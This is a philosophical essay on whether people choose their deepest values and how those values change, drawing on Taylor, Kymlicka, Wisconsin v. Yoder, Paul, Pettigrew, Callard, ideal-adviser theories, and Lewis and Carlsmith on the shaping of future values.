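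This reply works for believers who already value other people's freedom. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka asked why people who don't value it should accept Rawls's public identity. If nobody in a community can imagine revising the faith, a legal right to revise it may seem useless or even harmful to them. He discussed the Hutterites, Christians who hold all their property in common. When a colony in Manitoba expelled some members for joining another church, the expelled members asked for a share of what they had helped to build. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the colony in 1970. The former members kept their rights as citizens, as Rawls said converts do, but lost everything they had worked for. Rawls had made an exception for claims that depend on the abandoned religion, which in this case included the claim to a share of the farm. Kymlicka thought liberals should admit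 that they value the ability to revise one's ends in private life too, because otherwise they can't explain why members should be able to afford to leave.

### Views about selves and political programmes

Taylor agreed with liberals that a theory of the self does not commit anyone to a particular politics. His essay *Cross-Purposes* (1989) separates two disputes. The first, which he calls ontological, is about how to explain social life. Atomists explain a society and its goods by the properties and goods of individuals, while holists deny that this can be done. The second is about what to advocate, and divides people who put individual rights first from people who put the community first. Taylor found thinkers who held each of the four combinations.

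| | Puts individual rights first | Puts collective goods first |
|---|---|---|
| Atomist | Robert Nozick, the American libertarian | B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist who imagined a planned society |
| Holist | Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian liberal | Karl Marx |

Taylor identified with Humboldt's tradition, whose thinkers recognise how deeply society shapes people and also value liberty and individual differences. So a person can accept the critique of the detached chooser and still campaign for free speech.

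But Taylor thought the first dispute was relevant to the second. Sadian (2009), in *Arguing from Identity*, quotes his remark that ontology helps "to define the options it is meaningful to support by advocacy". Taylor's example was patriotism. Every state needs its people to pay taxes and sometimes to fight. A despot can use fear, but a free society depends on citizens who regard its institutions as their own. An atomist can explain why Taylor values the Montreal police, who give him a service he wants, but will struggle to explain why anyone would risk his life for a republic that was only a larger service of the same kind.

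Taylor thought that citizens with no shared idea of the good life might still be loyal to a shared idea of what is right, including each other's freedom to live differently. He therefore drew back from concluding that their state could not hold their loyalty. He still doubted that this kind of liberalism would suit every free society, and he was thinking of Canada as well as the United States. Quebec's government, for instance, openly tries to keep French alive, so it is not neutral about what its citizens value.

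### The Amish and the last two years of school

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), a United States Supreme Court case, shows how much can depend on whether people see a faith as chosen. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three fathers, two Old Order Amish and one from a related church, took their children out after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen. The fathers believed high school would draw the children into a worldly life and endanger their salvation. A local court convicted the fathers and fined them $5 each. The Supreme Court held that the convictions violated their right to practise their religion.

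If being Amish is a lifestyle that the parents chose, their case looks weak, because the law makes plenty of other parents who dislike high school send their children anyway. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the parents would have had no claim if they had rejected modern society for personal and philosophical reasons, as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond. They won because their way of life came from a shared religious conviction that governed almost everything they did. This reasoning is close to Sandel's point that some believers are bound by a faith they never chose.

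Justice William O. Douglas, who dissented in part, wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and might never get the chance if her parents ended her schooling. This is a serious worry for a liberal like Kymlicka. The parents may be unable to imagine themselves outside their faith, but a fourteen-year-old is still learning what she will later need to examine hers. Rawls asked for less. In *Political Liberalism* he wanted children in such groups to learn enough about their rights to know that leaving their religion is not a crime, and to be able to support themselves, but he did not want the state to teach them to value independence in the whole of their lives.

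The Amish complicate the contrast between a chosen faith and an unchosen one. They do not baptise infants, because they think people must take on the duties of the church voluntarily when they are old enough. An Amish woman therefore chooses to join, but in doing so she accepts an authority that she believes God already had over her. Both sides can agree that her decision should be free. They disagree about how much she needs to know of other lives before she makes it, and about who should bear the burden if learning more makes the Amish way of life harder to keep up.

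Replying to a critic, Taylor wrote that "a quite different view of the human condition" divided him from Kymlicka (quoted in Desouza, 1998, *Content and Context in the Philosophy of Charles Taylor*). Yet they agree on a good deal, including that people revise their values from within and that freedom matters because some things are worth doing. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about priority. Kymlicka gives great weight to people's ability to revise their ends, since any of those ends might be mistaken. Taylor would ask what else people might lose, because a language or a way of worship can disappear while every individual remains free to choose it. Kymlicka takes that loss seriously too, but he defends minority cultures because people need them to make sense of their options, whereas many members think their culture is worth keeping for its own sake.

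One of the children, fifteen-year-old Frieda Yoder, testified that her own religion forbade her to go to high school. Douglas thought this settled her case, and he joined the majority with respect to her father. If Kymlicka is right, her testimony may not settle the matter, because she had spent her life among people who agreed with her. Two more years at school would have given her more to compare her faith with, but would also have taken her away from the farm and the kitchen at the age when Amish children learn their community's way of life.

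## How people change their deepest values from within

Kymlicka's dairy farmer could use her other values to question her work. But if she questioned the hypergood by which she judges those values, it is unclear whether she could reason her way to another, or whether such changes just happen to people, as when someone comes to like olives.

### Taylor on questioning without a yardstick

Near the end of *Responsibility for Self*, Taylor discussed how people can question their deepest values. Someone wondering whether it is honest to smuggle a radio into the country has what he called a yardstick, because she knows what "honest" means. A utilitarian's yardstick is satisfaction. But a person can question the very terms in which she makes all such judgements, which Taylor called radical re-evaluation, and then she has no further yardstick. In a passage that Middelkoop quotes, he wrote that he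 would then have to rely on "my deepest unstructured sense of what is important". The person tries to put this sense into words, checks whether the words fit it, and tries again if they don't. This differs from radical choice because she starts from a sense of importance that she did not choose.

Suppose a union organiser has always put solidarity above everything. When he finds that a friend has been taking money from the strike fund, he says nothing, because he believes one never betrays a comrade. He expects to feel he has done the decent thing, but he feels ashamed. He wonders if he has started to respect the law, but he would still lie to the company without guilt. He wonders if he ever really valued solidarity, but he still could not cross a picket line. Finally he comes to think that solidarity meant not leaving people to face hardship alone, and that by protecting his friend he abandoned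 the families who live on the fund. This explains both his shame and why he still could not cross a picket line.

The organiser seems to be reasoning. He rejected two descriptions because they did not fit what he felt and did, and he can say what his old rule left out. Taylor would call this a transition that removes an error. If he had woken up one morning caring less about his comrades, he could not have explained the change this way.

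The main objection is that articulation can alter what it describes, a point Taylor also made in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, so the sense the organiser consults may change to suit his words. If he had settled on "solidarity is a sham", he might have felt cynical about picket lines within a month, and that description would then have fitted as well. Taylor can reply that people still cannot feel whatever they like, since the organiser could not make the first two descriptions fit by wanting them to. He can also test the third description on cases he was not thinking about, such as a member who refuses to strike because her child is ill. If he stands to get his friend's job, he has a reason to distrust that description.

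Taylor holds that no yardstick is correct for everyone, and that people therefore have a responsibility to keep re-examining their values. Middelkoop complains that the paper leaves out much of the argument for both claims. He tries to supply it by drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people first understand things by using them. A student taking notes, for example, hardly notices his pen until it runs dry. Likewise, the organiser had no need to ask what solidarity was until acting on it went wrong.

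Middelkoop answers the worry that anything goes without a yardstick by saying that people have different perspectives on a world they share. That shared world limits what the organiser can believe about the families, who are short of food whatever his perspective, but it limits his values less. A man whose deepest sense of importance is contempt for the weak could re-examine it just as carefully and only become clearer about his contempt. Taylor could appeal to some better end that the man cannot lucidly disown, an approach that Meijer notes he called the "ad hominem mode" of practical reasoning. But the man may have no such end.

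### Paul on choosing an unknown life

Some choices may give people values they do not yet have. The American philosopher L. A. Paul examined such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014), whose central example is becoming a parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* explains that she calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, as with tasting Vegemite for the first time. An experience is personally transformative if it changes something central to the person, such as her core preferences. On Paul's account, having a child is transformative in both ways.

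Each kind of change causes a separate problem for decision theory, which requires a value for every outcome. A woman deciding whether to have a child usually cares a lot about what motherhood would be like for her. If she cannot know this in advance, she cannot say how good that outcome would be. Even if she could, having the child might change her values. For example, someone who gives little thought to sleep may care about it very much after a month of night feeds.

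Many philosophers think prospective parents know more than this. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transformative experience, so becoming a parent would not be transformative for her. This reply is consistent, but it makes Paul's claim less informative, because any experience someone can foresee well enough no longer counts as transformative. Amy Kind argues that imagining parenthood is harder than imagining babysitting, but the difference is only one of degree, so a person with a good imagination might work up from one to the other. Harman's and Kind's arguments are less convincing for someone born deaf who is considering an operation to hear.

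Others accept that the woman does not know what motherhood is like, but deny that she needs to. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. It would be rational to look. The woman might similarly learn from parents' reports that motherhood is good without learning what it is like. But these reports vary, and Sarah Moss has explained why they may be hard to apply to oneself. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, then a woman who may decline one cannot conclude that she has a 50 per cent chance of finding it miraculous.

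Paul replies mainly by appealing to authenticity. She argues that someone who relies on other people's ratings is not choosing on the basis of what the life would be like for her, and that in such a personal decision she should assign the value herself. This is reasonable, but it probably matters less for highest goods than for parenthood. A woman who thinks she may have a vocation as a nun cares more about whether God is calling her than about how it feels to pray before dawn. Paul allows that people can properly ignore what an outcome is like when the stakes are moral. So the critics of the detached chooser can largely set aside Paul's first problem, but they still face the second, because the convent may change what the woman counts as a good reason to be there.

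The English philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example of someone who foresees a change like this and dreads it. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit a large estate, which he means to give to the peasants. He knows that wealth may change him, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to give it. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think that he has ceased to exist. She may one day have to choose between keeping this promise and doing what the middle-aged man asks, when he says that he was young and foolish. It is not obvious that the younger man has the better claim to speak for her husband.

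### Pettigrew on counting every self

The British philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, recalls that he spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, and then wrote a book on how to choose when one's values may change. He came to treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. Economists have ways of combining many people's preferences into a group decision, and Pettigrew combines the preferences of one person's selves in a similar way. Each self scores each option, each score gets a weight, and the person should choose the option with the highest weighted total.

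Suppose a man with no religion is thinking of joining a strict one. He rates his present life 6, and if he stays as he is, he will still rate it 6 in ten years. He rates the religious life only 2 now, but would rate it 9 once he had lived it.

| | Present self | Later self | Equal weights | Later self has 4/7 of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Converting | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 6 |

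If *w* is the later self's share of the weight, converting scores 2(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, or 2 + 7*w*, while staying scores 6. With equal weights, converting scores only 5.5, so he should stay. Converting scores higher only if the later self has more than 4/7 of the weight, or about 57 per cent.

Pettigrew can also allow for uncertainty about how the man will change. Suppose 70 per cent of converts come to score the life 9, while the rest go on scoring it 2. The later self's expected score is then 6.9, and converting is the better choice only if that self gets more than about 82 per cent of the weight. The man could estimate these chances by asking people who have joined, without having to know what their prayers are like.

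These calculations require firm numbers, which people may not have. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, ask whether people facing such decisions have any preferences to base them on. The man may give the religious life a 2 after a dull service and a 5 after a funeral at which the congregation was kind to him. In that case he is still finding out what he values and cannot yet do the calculation.

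The selves also need a common scale. A utility function's unit is arbitrary, so doubling all the convert's numbers would leave his preferences unchanged. But his 9 would become 18, and with equal weights, converting would then score higher, 10 to 6. Paul doubts that anyone can make meaningful comparisons between selves. Pettigrew proposes scaling their utility functions to one another by matching intervals. For example, if relief from the same toothache mattered equally to the present self and the convert, it could serve as a unit for both. This seems workable for toothache, but a convert may come to see even pain differently, perhaps as something to offer up to God.

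Paul's other objection is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as third parties. The man wants to know whether the convert will be *him*, and does not think of the convert as a neighbour whose interests he must respect. Pettigrew could answer that people already treat their future selves a little like this when they pay into a pension for an old person whose tastes they cannot predict. The comparison is partly fair, but people usually expect to keep most of their values into old age, and the Russian did not expect to keep his as a landowner.

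Letting the later self decide would not help either. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) imagines someone who knows that she will wish she were single if she marries, and wish she were married if she doesn't. Bykvist argues that a person deciding what to do for her own good should ignore how she would feel about a life she didn't lead, such as what she would think of marriage if she stayed single. She can still compare how content she would be with marriage if she married and with single life if she stayed single.

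### Who sets the weights

A later self may also approve of a change only because the change gave him new values. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this worry about government "nudges", which are meant to steer people towards choices they will endorse by their own standards. Pettigrew (2022) discusses the worry in *Nudging for changing selves*. Suppose a cult reliably brings its recruits to score their new life 10. A man who scores it 2 today should then join if he gives his later self more than half the weight. The more completely the cult can change his values, the more strongly the calculation favours joining.

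He can avoid this by giving the cult's recruit very little weight, but then he needs a reason to treat that recruit differently from a convert to the religion. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that values can change because of outside forces, from within, or with no specific catalyst. It isn't enough for him to say that the recruit's values came from outside, because a good teacher is an outside force too. His real objection is probably that the cult lies to its members and cuts them off from their friends. He has to make that judgement of worth before he can do the sum.

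If he sets the weights by his present values, he may give the convert so little weight that the convert's 9 can never affect the decision. If he sets them as the convert would, he has almost converted already. He might average the two weights instead. If the present self would give the later one 50 per cent of the weight and the convert would ask for 90 per cent, the average is 70 per cent, which favours converting by 6.9 to 6. But averaging gives both selves an equal say over the weights, and someone must decide that this is fair. A chooser who belonged to neither side could decide, but he would be the detached chooser again, choosing between selves instead of values.

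Pettigrew doesn't need such a chooser. The man can set the weights using values he already has and expects to keep, such as fairness to whoever will have to live with the decision. He would be like Neurath's sailors, who stand on some planks of their ship while they replace others. An idealised self who knew both lives might set the weights better, but he cannot consult one. A drawback of this reply is that two men with identical scores may reasonably choose different weights because one of them suspects that the religion is true. We can use the sum to work out how much the decision depends on that suspicion, but not whether he is right to have it.

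### Opting, converting and drifting

The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that decision theory does not apply to decisions like this. In *Big Decisions* (2006, published online in 2017), she compared the theory with Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but not for subatomic particles or outer space. She thought decision theory likewise applies only to ordinary, middle-sized decisions. Very small decisions need no reason, as when a shopper takes one of twenty identical tins of soup. Very big decisions change a person's core beliefs and desires and cannot be reversed.

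Ullmann-Margalit had been working on the idea for two decades. *Opting*, an abstract from 1984–85, already contrasted big decisions of this kind, which she called opting, with converting and drifting. A person opts when she knowingly makes such a decision while another course is open to her. She converts when the new life is so compelling that she hardly has an alternative to weigh, as with Saul on the road to Damascus. She drifts when she takes one small step after another and finds that her life has changed without her having decided to change it. People often fall in love this way. No single smile, coffee or dinner changes a person's life, but after thirty years of marriage a woman may be unable to say what she would care about if she had gone home early.

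Ullmann-Margalit told the story of a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as his friends had. He eventually had a child, became boring and was happy. He had become what he once feared, but by his new standards he had nothing to regret. Ullmann-Margalit concluded that there is no single set of preferences by which to judge such a choice rationally. She argued that a calculation of expected utility could not justify it, though she did not mean that people who make such choices are acting against reason.

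Ullmann-Margalit may have underestimated how much of a person survives a big decision. The new father presumably cared about his wife, his work and telling the truth both before and after, so he could have used those values to judge the change. But she can reply that those values might not have settled the question. A kind and honest man can be witty at parties or contented at home with a baby, and his kindness and honesty give him little reason to prefer either life. His choice would still depend on whether he used the preferences he had before becoming a father or the ones he had afterward.

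### Callard on learning to value something new

The American philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that people often acquire values neither by opting, which involves a choice at a particular time, nor by drifting, which may involve no choice at all. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she would like to love classical music. It mostly bores her now, and she has to work to stay awake. A classmate who only wants a good mark would gladly take the mark without the music, but the student would think that missed the point.

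In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson. The values a person acquires are either continuous with her old ones or not. If they are, she is only working out the implications of who she already was, and if they are not, something has changed her but she has not changed herself. Callard responds that the person's present efforts depend on the values she is trying to acquire. A music student's efforts, for example, get their point from the love of music she is working towards. Similarly, a child's wobbly letters make sense as attempts at letters she cannot write yet.

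Callard calls this process aspiration. It is not a choice in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, because the student cannot decide to love music. According to *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, she rejects the idea that becoming someone new comes down to a single decision. Signing up for the class takes an afternoon, but most of the work comes later, in hours of listening. Aspiration is not drift either, because the student is trying to come to love music and notices when she fails. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard distinguishes aspiration from the more familiar progress of learning to live up to values one already holds, and argues that a liberal arts education is a standard case of aspiration.

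The student cannot yet act for the full value of music, because she does not appreciate it. If she acted only for something she already wanted, such as impressing her friends, she would have no reason to keep listening once they were impressed. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) describes a kind of reason between these two. The student acts on the value of music as far as she can grasp it, knows that her grasp is defective, and feels a need to improve it. Such reasons are awkward for philosophers who think that a person can find out what she has reason to do by reflecting carefully on what already motivates her. The student could do this and still not hear what her teacher hears in a quartet.

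Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no real desire to engage in them. He finds her examples strangely joyless and thinks she oddly restricts what can count as a reason for pursuing something. Real music students usually like some of what they hear. A student who loves one slow movement has an ordinary reason to look for more like it, and may not need a proleptic one.

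Wolfson is probably right about most students, and Callard's account would be more lifelike if her student enjoyed herself more. But liking one slow movement does not explain why the student blames herself when the rest of the symphony bores her. She could conclude that the symphony is dull apart from that movement. If she thinks she is missing something, she is judging her response by a standard she cannot yet apply, and Callard wants to explain that judgment.

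Callard's student has to change more than Taylor's re-evaluator, the organiser, did. He was trying to describe something he had cared about for years, whereas she is trying to care about something that still mostly doesn't move her. So she depends more on other people, and has to trust that her teacher hears something worth hearing. Plenty Coups had less help than she does, because no Crow had yet lived the life he was leading his people into.

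This trust can also mislead her. A recruit to the cult might be an aspirant in Callard's sense. He has a faint grasp of the wisdom his leader promises, and he takes his boredom and doubts as signs that he needs to improve. Callard can reply that she was explaining how people can acquire values rationally, and never claimed that whatever they aspire to is worth having. But the recruit needs to know whether he is learning or giving in, and he cannot tell from the feeling that he is missing something. It would help to know whether he may put his doubts to the leader, and what happens to people who leave. The music student can leave her class at any time. If she still hears nothing in the quartets after two years, she may decide that she has no ear for them, or that they are not as good as her teacher thinks.

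## Whether an idealised self could judge from outside

A recruit who cannot tell whether he is learning or giving in might wish he could consult himself at the end of the process, when he knows everything and is under nobody's influence. Several philosophers have proposed a theory based on roughly this wish, in which something is good for someone if a fully informed, clear-thinking version of him would want him to want it. This idealised self might be able to judge the person's values from outside, which the critics say nobody can do.

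### Railton's adviser

Luke Muehlhauser and his pseudonymous co-author crazy88 trace the idea to the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick in 1874. Rawls also held a form of it. He thought a person's good was the plan of life they would decide on after careful reflection, knowing the relevant facts and what it would be like to carry out the plan.

The American philosopher Peter Railton gave a more exact version in *Moral Realism* (1986). He began with what a person happens to want, which he compared to a taste. Sugar is sweet to someone because of facts about both the sugar and the person, and the same is true of anything else that attracts them. But people often want things out of ignorance or confusion, so Railton proposed a better judge, an idealised version of the person who is free of both.

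1. Take an actual person, A, with all his wants.
2. Give him unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, and complete knowledge of his body, mind, history and circumstances. He has now become A+.
3. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, if he were to find himself in A's place.
4. The facts about A that lead A+ to his answer give A an "objective interest", and something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy such an interest.

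Railton asks what A+, the fully informed version of A, would want A to want, rather than what A+ would want for himself, because the two have different needs. For example, A may badly need information that A+ already has.

Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which Lonnie cannot tell from how he feels, and that milk would upset his stomach further. He also knows that Lonnie would not enjoy clear fluids much but that they would help quickly, so he would want Lonnie to want them. Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of his dehydration and the rest of his condition, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them, and that the same facts explain the recommendation.

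Lonnie-Plus is therefore more like a doctor than a lawgiver. He knows more than Lonnie, but he doesn't judge from outside Lonnie's concerns, since Lonnie already wants to feel better. Loeb (1995) thinks theories of this kind attract people because they perfect a person's knowledge without changing what moves him, but he also thinks they fail. The trouble begins when the adviser has to compare whole lives instead of drinks, because learning enough to compare them may change what moves him.

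### Knowing every life from within

The American philosopher David Sobel argued against these theories in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). He claimed that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to live another without bias.

Suppose an adviser had to say whether Frieda Yoder should remain Amish or become a pianist. The adviser would need to know what it is like to be an Amish woman who has never seriously pictured another life. If she had lived as a pianist first, she would remember the applause while milking the cows, a memory Frieda would not have. The applause might strike her as vanity if she had been Amish first. Her verdict could depend on which life she lived first, and either way she would not know both lives as the women who live them do.

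As a remedy, Sobel considered having the adviser live each life, forget it before starting the next, and get all her memories back at the end. But this procedure might drive her mad. She would also remember the Amish life as someone who had lived a great many others, so her memory of it might be quite unlike the original experience.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe two more of Sobel's objections. The first is that people's outlooks change with age, so an adviser constructed from a woman at twenty may disagree with one constructed from her at sixty, and listening to only one of them seems arbitrary. The second is that an adviser used to perfection might decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead, much as someone might despair of her life after an accident damaged her mind. That judgment would show that the ordinary life was much worse than the adviser's, but not that it was bad.

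Murphy (1999) likens Sobel's objection to Sandel's attack on the chooser without ends of its own. Sobel's adviser has lived by everybody's ends, but she may have lost her character as completely as a chooser who has no ends. Murphy quotes Sobel's suggestion that people's limitations help shape what they can value. A village doctor may love her valley as she does partly because she never had forty other homes to compare it with.

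Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, replied in *Against utilitarianism* that Sobel expects the adviser never to make a mistake, and that his arguments lose their force if she can make one. Gwern also reports Anton Tupa's argument that a judge can assess a life accurately without taking up its point of view. People normally give advice this way. A midwife without children may know more about childbirth than most mothers, although she does not know what giving birth feels like.

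Railton can allow for mistakes by A+ because he thinks facts about A, not A+'s verdict, make something good for A. He foresaw that giving someone full information might disturb the psychology it was meant to reveal, and compared this to a measuring instrument affecting what it measures. But a physicist who corrects for interference has some independent idea of what she is measuring. If Frieda's adviser, who was supposed to settle what is good for Frieda, comes to prefer the piano, someone else has to decide whether the adviser has seen more of what is good for Frieda or has merely become a pianist.

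### Advice from a stranger

The American philosopher Connie Rosati (1995), who named these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, raised a different objection. She thought that what is good for a person must connect with what she can care about. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. To understand how this feels to them, her adviser has to be able to sympathise with them. But if the woman herself lacks sympathy, she may not care what the adviser wishes. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it, which gives her no reason to order the chocolate pie.

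Railton has part of an answer, because A+ says what he would want in A's place and is supposed to allow for A's tastes. For example, Lonnie-Plus considered how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear fluids. But the blunt woman wants to know whether she should become more sympathetic, and her adviser can allow for her lack of sympathy without settling whether she should keep it.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, proposed counting a person's ideals among her motives. If the blunt woman admires her gentle grandmother and wishes she were more like her, the adviser's sympathy is relevant to something she already cares about. That seems right, and she is then rather like Callard's music student, who trusts a teacher because she wants to hear what the teacher hears. But then the woman listens because of her ideal, not because the adviser knows more. If she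 thought tact was a polite form of lying, she would have no such reason to listen to the same well-informed adviser.

Rosati also doubted that an ideal adviser is possible. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream does not change a person's tastes, but someone choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of determined obtuseness is deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is puzzling, but not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything about the options, but not to one who knows only as much as the person herself could know.

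That more modest adviser is easier to believe in, and most people would benefit from her advice. But she is still the same woman, only calmer and better informed, and she judges by the same values.

### Why improve the judge?

The Israeli philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that a person's desires make things good for her should want to improve those desires first. People charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time and the watch may be wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would do no harm. Likewise, Enoch argued, informing and calming a person before asking what she wants makes sense if her desires are a way of detecting goods that exist independently of them, but much less sense if her desires create those goods. Taylor could welcome this argument, since people's habit of thinking twice would suggest that they believe there is something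 to get right.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defended the practice, although he had attacked full-information theories. He thought people need accurate information because they want to respond to what an option is really like. A man who has never tasted pineapple may not want it even if he would enjoy it. Someone testing which ice cream he likes best clears his palate between flavours to get a true impression of each, and he can do this without believing that one flavour is objectively the best. Enoch conceded that his objection does not apply to philosophers who openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value.

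Sobel's answer is convincing about ice cream, because the person's liking stays much the same while he collects information. It helps less when the information changes his liking, or when he has two values and needs to know which should give way. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's account either has no authority over a person or is circular. The blunt woman shows both problems. If her adviser's wishes are just another natural fact, she can disregard them, and if we choose a sympathetic adviser because sympathy makes for good advice, we have already decided that she ought to be sympathetic.

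### Choosing the procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that even adults' values are not fully fixed, and that people sometimes have to shape themselves, like clay, instead of asking what shape they already have. This makes it hard to say what an ideal version of someone would be.

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith imagined a robot whose goal was written in one part of its program. An engineer could make the robot much smarter and then check that the goal had not changed. Human values are not recorded separately like this. A person's desires, habits and principles are tangled together and often conflict, and the theory uses the idealised self to work out what the person values. So nobody can compare the result with the original values to see whether idealisation has clarified or replaced them.

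Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If full information includes having read the novel, her ideal self is an egoist who would say that it had opened her eyes. Before reading it, though, she may think it would corrupt her. Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors and cannot explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand. Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies, and he does not see what could settle whether that preference would be a mistake.

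A person cannot pick the right procedure from the facts alone, because even knowing every fact would not tell him how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. What he ends up valuing may also depend on the order in which he learned the facts. Using the procedure he already favours may not help, since he may be torn between several or favour a bad one. A man who wants to protect his beliefs from inquiry, for example, would choose a procedure that left him ignorant. Nor can he use the procedure he would favour once idealised, because he needs a procedure to find out which one that is. Almost any procedure can also produce someone who approves of it, as a successful cult does. The man weighing up conversion had the same trouble when he tried to set the weights for his later self.

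Carlsmith still sees some use in idealising, since different procedures may agree on a good deal. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend his life eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that this would be a mistake. Where the procedures disagree, he thinks people have to choose which idealised self to trust, and that this choice helps to create their values. He sees the likeness to existentialism and admits that he hasn't worked the idea out. When a friend was upset that his ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend would be free to reject that self.

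This sounds like Sartre, but Taylor's objection to radical choice does not apply to the friend, who already hates cruelty and would reject Voldemort for that reason. Carlsmith takes the contrast between receiving and creating values from Chang.

In 2004 the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the same kind of idealising to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a very powerful AI should work out people's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what they would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", so far as their wishes agreed. Muehlhauser and crazy88 observe that Yudkowsky wanted to find out what people value rather than define value, so his method can still work despite some errors that would make an ideal-adviser theory false. They suggest that the AI might simulate many versions of each person and let them vote and bargain. But if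 most of a person's possible lives would drive him insane, choosing the versions at random could give the insane ones a majority. Excluding them requires someone to decide which versions count as insane, and "the people we wished we were" already depends on what people wish now.

### Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis had described a darker version of such a project in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He believed in an objective morality that cultures everywhere have broadly recognised, which he called the Tao, after the Chinese word for "way". In his view, people can improve this morality only by relying on it. They cannot replace it with instinct, for example, because having an instinct does not show that they should obey it.

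Lewis then imagined that science gives one generation the power to decide what all later people will value. He called the few who hold this power "the conditioners". A Roman father who believes it is sweet to die for one's country, and tells his son so, hands on a value that binds him too. If he doesn't believe it, and only finds it useful for his son to think so, he treats the boy as a poultry-keeper treats his birds. The conditioners would treat everyone this way. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Lewis denied that duty could guide them, since they are deciding whether anyone will go on having a sense of duty: "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." He concluded that they would act only on their impulses, and probably on the desire for their own pleasure above all, because impulses can still move people who no longer believe that anything has authority over them. Humanity,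 having conquered nature, would then be ruled by the impulses that nature happened to give a few people.

Carlsmith's reply, *On the Abolition of Man*, grants Lewis a lot. Carlsmith thinks advanced AI may give a single generation something like the conditioners' power. He agrees that if there is an objective good, losing sight of it by mistake would be terrible, and he is less certain than many of his readers that there is none. He also accepts that people who reject objective values cannot easily explain how moral teaching differs from conditioning. For example, a mother who teaches her small daughter to share can't first check whether the girl would endorse the lesson, because the girl has few settled values to check it against.

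Carlsmith points out that Lewis's argument gives no reason to believe in the Tao, Lewis's term for objective values. If life without such values would be a tyranny, people might hope that they exist, but that is not evidence that they do. Carlsmith also denies that someone who regards his values as natural facts has to stop caring about them. If Lewis's conditioners, who shape the values of future people, were asked whether to make everyone love cruelty instead of joy, they could refuse because they love joy and do not want a cruel world. Lewis would object that the love of joy is the value in question. Carlsmith answers that the conditioners would be using their own present love of joy to choose which of the two future people will love.

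A mother who refused a pill that would end her love for her children would be reasoning in this way. She may know that hormones helped to produce that love, but she would refuse for the children's sake, and few people would think her choice arbitrary. It would be arbitrary if she could give no reason for it, but she can. Her reason relies on something she already cares about, but Lewis himself thought that all moral reasoning has to start from inside a morality.

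If Lewis is right about the Tao, he still has an advantage over her. Someone who loved cruelty could refuse a pill for kindness in the same way. Carlsmith could call him cruel and try to stop him. But if there are no objective values, Carlsmith could not also say, as Lewis and Taylor would want to, that the man has failed to recognise something that exists regardless of what anyone feels.

Carlsmith also denies that everyone who influences other people's values is a tyrant. Creating a person who will love joy is different from seizing someone who loves paper clips and altering her brain, because the new person had no earlier values to override and makes free choices based on the values he has. When people already exist, Carlsmith thinks it matters whether they consent, understand what they are getting into, and can leave. He would let someone try to change his mind with thought experiments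 but not by rewiring his neurons, although both would alter his brain. People who believe in objective values need these distinctions too, because a church that had the true faith would still not be entitled to force it on people.

Lewis is right about conditioners who have suspended all their values at once. They would be like Frankfurt's wanton. Lewis's argument does not apply to people who can describe where their values came from and still hold them, although they cannot work out what to do from that description alone.

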